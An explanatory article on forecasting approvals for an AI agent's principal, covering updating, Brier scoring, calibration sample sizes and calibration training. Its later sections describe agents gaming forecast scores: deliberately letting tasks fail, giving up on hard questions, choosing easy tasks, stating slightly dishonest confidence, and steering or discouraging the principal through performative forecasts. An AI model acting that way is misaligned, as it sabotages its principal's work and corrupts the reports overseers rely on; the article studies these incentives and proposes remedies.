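Silence can raise the odds of approval if a gatekeeper refuses quickly and approves slowly. Suppose an office rejects hopeless applications in the first month and sends the rest to a committee. If 90% of eventual approvals and 50% of eventual refusals are still undecided on day 30, an 82% chance of approval rises to 89% for an application that is undecided that day. Silence would be an even better sign under a rule that lets an applicant go ahead if nobody objects within 30 days.

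*ForesightFlow (2026)*, which models prediction-market questions of the form "Will this happen by a given date?", shows that, without news, the chance can only stay level or fall until the event occurs. That holds when the event is the only thing to wait for. But an application can also be refused, and each day without a refusal can raise the chance of approval.

### Revising by the right amount

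Language models are better at judging which direction to move a forecast than how far to move it. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) paired forecasting questions with 1,613 news items and compared each model's change in forecast with that of human forecasters on Metaculus. The models often moved their forecasts in the right direction but by much too little. The models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the human forecasters' update is only a proxy for the correct one.

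The problem seems to remain in newer models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes tests in which models saw up to 16 pieces of biological evidence one at a time. On average, every model became more confident after supporting evidence and less confident after contrary evidence. But the model with the best Brier score was worse than two other models at adjusting its confidence by the right amount, so a good forecasting record doesn't guarantee good updates.

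When the office hasn't replied, the agent can avoid the problem by calculating the probability in code from the office's records. For less regular news, such as a neighbour's letter, it can keep a written summary of the evidence beside its current probability and revise both together. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting agent that works this way. On 400 past forecasts, it had the best overall score of the agents compared.

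In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed over 400,000 predictions people made in a four-year tournament on world politics, and found that the best forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Weaker forecasters tended to restate their first judgement or to make rare, large changes. People who made small changes did better partly because their first forecasts were more accurate, which left them less to correct. When someone whose approval is needed gives an answer, an agent should make the full change at once, even if it is large, because one refusal can rightly take an estimate from 62% to zero.

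The agent should tell the principal at once if a revised estimate could change what she does next, and save other revisions for the agreed decision dates. The principal who could gain €40,000 or lose €50,000 needed a chance above 56% to go ahead, so the agent should report a fall from 62% to 54% immediately, but a fall to 58% can wait. She should recalculate that threshold as the project proceeds, leaving out rent she has already paid and can't recover. If the agent doesn't know her threshold, a change of ten percentage points is a reasonable trigger for an immediate report, though any such number is a matter of judgement.

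### Keeping score

The agent should log every forecast before the outcome is known, with the date, the exact definition of success, the evidence and the model version. It should then score its forecast for each approval as well as for the whole task. If the café gets everything except the alcohol licence, for example, the agent should score the licence as a failure and the other approvals as successes.

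| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord's consent | 95% | 1 | 0.003 |
| Food registration | 98% | 1 | 0.000 |
| Seating permit | 90% | 1 | 0.010 |
| Alcohol licence | 82% | 0 | 0.672 |
| All four, eventually | 62% | 0 | 0.384 |

The separate approvals give the agent four outcomes from one café and show where it went wrong. The agent needs the last row to find an approval it left off its list or a mistake in how it combined the others.

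A forecast that changes over time needs a scoring rule. In the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied, each forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, and the organisers averaged the daily scores. If the agent gave the licence an 82% chance for 90 days and 69% for the next 60, and the office then refused, its average score would be 0.59, compared with 0.67 without the revision. The agent should also score its first forecast separately, because the principal relied on that one when she signed the lease.

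The agent should also log abandoned and pending cases. Qi and colleagues excluded 157 open fixes when they calculated their 57% merge rate. The rate would be 50% if maintainers merged none of those fixes and 62% if they merged all of them. A forecast with a deadline avoids this uncertainty, because anything still pending on that date counts as a 0, as does any case the agent gives up on. If the principal drops the plan for her own reasons, the agent can leave the case out of the score, but it should keep the entry and record the reason so that nobody can quietly remove failures.

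### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose the agent has made 50 forecasts of 80% and knows all the outcomes. Even if it is perfectly calibrated, chance will move the observed success rate. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that movement, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

or about six percentage points. A perfectly calibrated agent would have between 35 and 45 successes about 95% of the time, which is anything from 70% to 90%. An agent whose forecasts of 80% really came true only 70% of the time would land in that range more often than not. Fifty forecasts can expose an agent that is overconfident by 30 points, but they can easily miss one that is overconfident by ten.

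Detecting smaller calibration errors takes far more data. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) estimates that standard measures that cover all confidence levels together need over 10,000 samples to detect a miscalibration of 2%.

A principal can learn little about an agent's calibration from five projects. A calibrated agent that gives each project an 80% chance of success will see all five succeed 33% of the time, and three or fewer succeed 26% of the time. An agent whose true success rate is 50% will still succeed on at least four of the five 19% of the time. The principal would learn more from the combined record of everyone who has used the same agent for similar work.

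Even 50 outcomes may provide only as much evidence as a much smaller independent sample if they come from the same gatekeepers. One Android project supplied 41 of the fixes in Qi and colleagues' data and merged 95% of them. Without that project, the merge rate for its category falls from 55% to 47%. Those results are good evidence about that project but weak evidence about others. Similarly, if one licensing official decides ten applications, a change in that official's strictness can cause all ten to fail.

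*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that allow for such clusters. If outcomes within a cluster always agree, each cluster counts as one observation. For clusters of equal size *m*, a common approximation is

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. Suppose the 50 forecasts concern five offices, with ten applications each.

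| Correlation within an office | Effective number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 6 points |
| 0.3 | 14 | 11 points |
| 1 | 5 | 18 points |

### Training an agent to be calibrated

A record of outcomes can also train the model itself. Untrained agents are mostly overconfident, and Hathidara tried to correct this in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that plays text games set in a household. The method works as follows:

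1. The agent attempts each task six times. At every step it chooses an action and states its confidence, *c*, that the attempt will eventually succeed.
2. Each attempt ends in success (*Y* = 1) or failure (*Y* = 0), and that result becomes the label for every step in the attempt.
3. Each step earns 1 − (*c* − *Y*)² for its stated confidence.
4. Training makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that succeeded, and statements of confidence that earned more than the group's average.

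The reward in step 3 is one minus the Brier score, so the algebra given earlier for that score applies here too. If the true chance of success is *p*, the reward to expect is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

which is highest when *c* equals *p*.

The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 in all four versions that Hathidara trained, while the share of tasks completed stayed at about 20%. Much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. That 6% is lower than the completion rate because failed attempts take more steps. A model that gave 6% at every step would have had almost no calibration error, but its estimates would not have helped a user tell which attempts were more likely to succeed.

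Discrimination also improved somewhat. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. It got no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although in a second game it did improve at this in the first few steps.

All four versions also had a small extra reward for avoiding extreme confidence or for spreading out the estimates, so none tests the rule above on its own. This extra reward can favor a slightly dishonest answer. In one version, an agent with a 20% chance of success would earn the most reward by stating 29%. The results come from models of 7 and 14 billion parameters in simulated worlds, and the live trial in a simulated web shop was inconclusive.

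Permits would be much harder to train on, because the main run used 2,880 attempts and no licensing office will decide the same application six times. A developer could instead train a model to forecast events it doesn't take part in. *FutureWorld* (2026) does this with questions about real events, using the negative Brier score as the reward, and the forecasts improved over successive days of training.

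### When the forecaster also does the work

An agent that prepares the applications can improve its Brier score without forecasting any better. If it honestly gives a task a 60% chance, its expected score is 0.24. If it forecasts 0% and lets the task fail, it scores 0, the best possible score. An agent can nearly always make a task fail, but it can't reliably make one succeed.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that training can produce this behaviour. The researchers used different rewards to train a small model to answer questions and state its confidence. The table shows the share of correct answers on one set of questions.

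| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct answer, minus Brier score | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correct answer, minus twice the Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some models learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. With the doubled penalty, the model gave up more often on harder questions, because failing deliberately can score better than trying. If a model has a chance *p* of success and reports it honestly, its expected score is *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, while failing deliberately scores zero. With the single penalty, the expected score is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², so it always rises with the chance of success. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, so the incentive doesn't always take effect.

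Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the single-penalty reward favours both honesty and the best available answer. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, it cut calibration error on their question set from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. Hathidara's training also rewards both success and calibration, which may be why success didn't decline.

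Nobody appears to have caught an agent sabotaging a permit to protect its forecast, but a developer who trains or selects agents on forecast accuracy alone would reward that behavior. The café's agent, for example, could change how accurate its 42% estimate looks by sending one form late.

Choosing easy tasks is a milder way to game the score, because forecasts for near-certain permits get better Brier scores than forecasts for competitive grants. The principal can prevent this by assigning the tasks herself, or by comparing each score with the one that forecasting the base rate would have produced on the same task. The tournament organisers gave anyone who skipped a question the average score of those who answered it, so avoiding hard questions brought no advantage.

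### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the result by changing what its reader does. If the agent reports a low chance, the principal may put less effort into measuring the pavement and talking to the neighbours, which lowers the chance further. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyses this situation, using *f*(*p*) for the chance of the event once the forecaster has announced *p*. A forecast is accurate if *f*(*p*) = *p*, and the paper calls such a *p* a *fixed point*.

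When people act on a forecast, there may be several forecasts that would each prove accurate. In one example, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Any of 10%, 60% or 90% would turn out to be accurate if the newspaper published it. The newspaper therefore can't choose among them on accuracy alone, though the choice would matter to the bank's customers.

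Even when only one forecast would match the true chance once reported, a different forecast may get a better expected Brier score. Suppose each percentage point added to the café's forecast raises the true chance by half a point, because the principal tries harder.

| | Opens on time | Gets everything eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecast | 42% | 62% |
| Expected score | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Forecast with the best expected score | 0% | 100% |
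| True chance after that forecast | 21% | 81% |
| Expected score | 0.210 | 0.190 |

The agent scores best when its forecast pushes the true chance towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. For the café's deadline, that means discouraging the principal until her chance of meeting it has halved. The distortion shrinks quickly when the forecast has less effect on the outcome. If each point of change in the forecast moved the true chance by only a tenth of a point, the best-scoring forecast for the second column would be about 63%.

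Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that normally rewards honesty can fail in this way. With only two outcomes, such as success and failure, a designer can make the error as small as desired, but only by using a rule that penalizes mistakes enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, this is impossible in general. Their simulations use simple invented worlds, and the theory assumes a forecaster that knows how its forecasts affect people and cares only about its score. Today's agents may not fit that description, but training on scores pushes them towards it.

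One remedy is to change the training reward so that the forecaster treats the outcome as fixed when it adjusts its forecast. If it repeats this as new outcomes arrive, then under suitable conditions it settles on a fixed point, a forecast that matches the odds after people have reacted to it, instead of steering toward the most predictable outcome. Prediction markets come close to the same result when each trader is too small to move the price much.

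The agent can also forecast separately for each choice the principal might make. It could report a 62% chance if she pays for revisions and 47% if she doesn't. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that this restores a single correct answer, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through that choice. In their example, a government responds to a forecast of many Covid-19 cases by imposing distancing, which makes the forecast wrong. Separate forecasts for distancing and no distancing can both be right.

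Agents can still game ordinary scoring rules, because nobody observes what would have happened under the option the principal rejects. An agent could call the harder plan hopeless, steer her to the easy one and score well. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making forecasters compete for a fixed total reward. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the principal towards a predictable plan, because doing so helps its rival just as much. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation.

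For a single café, the practical step is to have a second agent, which does none of the work, make the forecast. The principal can judge the first agent by whether its applications are complete and on time, and the second by the accuracy of its forecasts. The second agent could still influence her through its report, but it couldn't post the form late to make its forecast come true.
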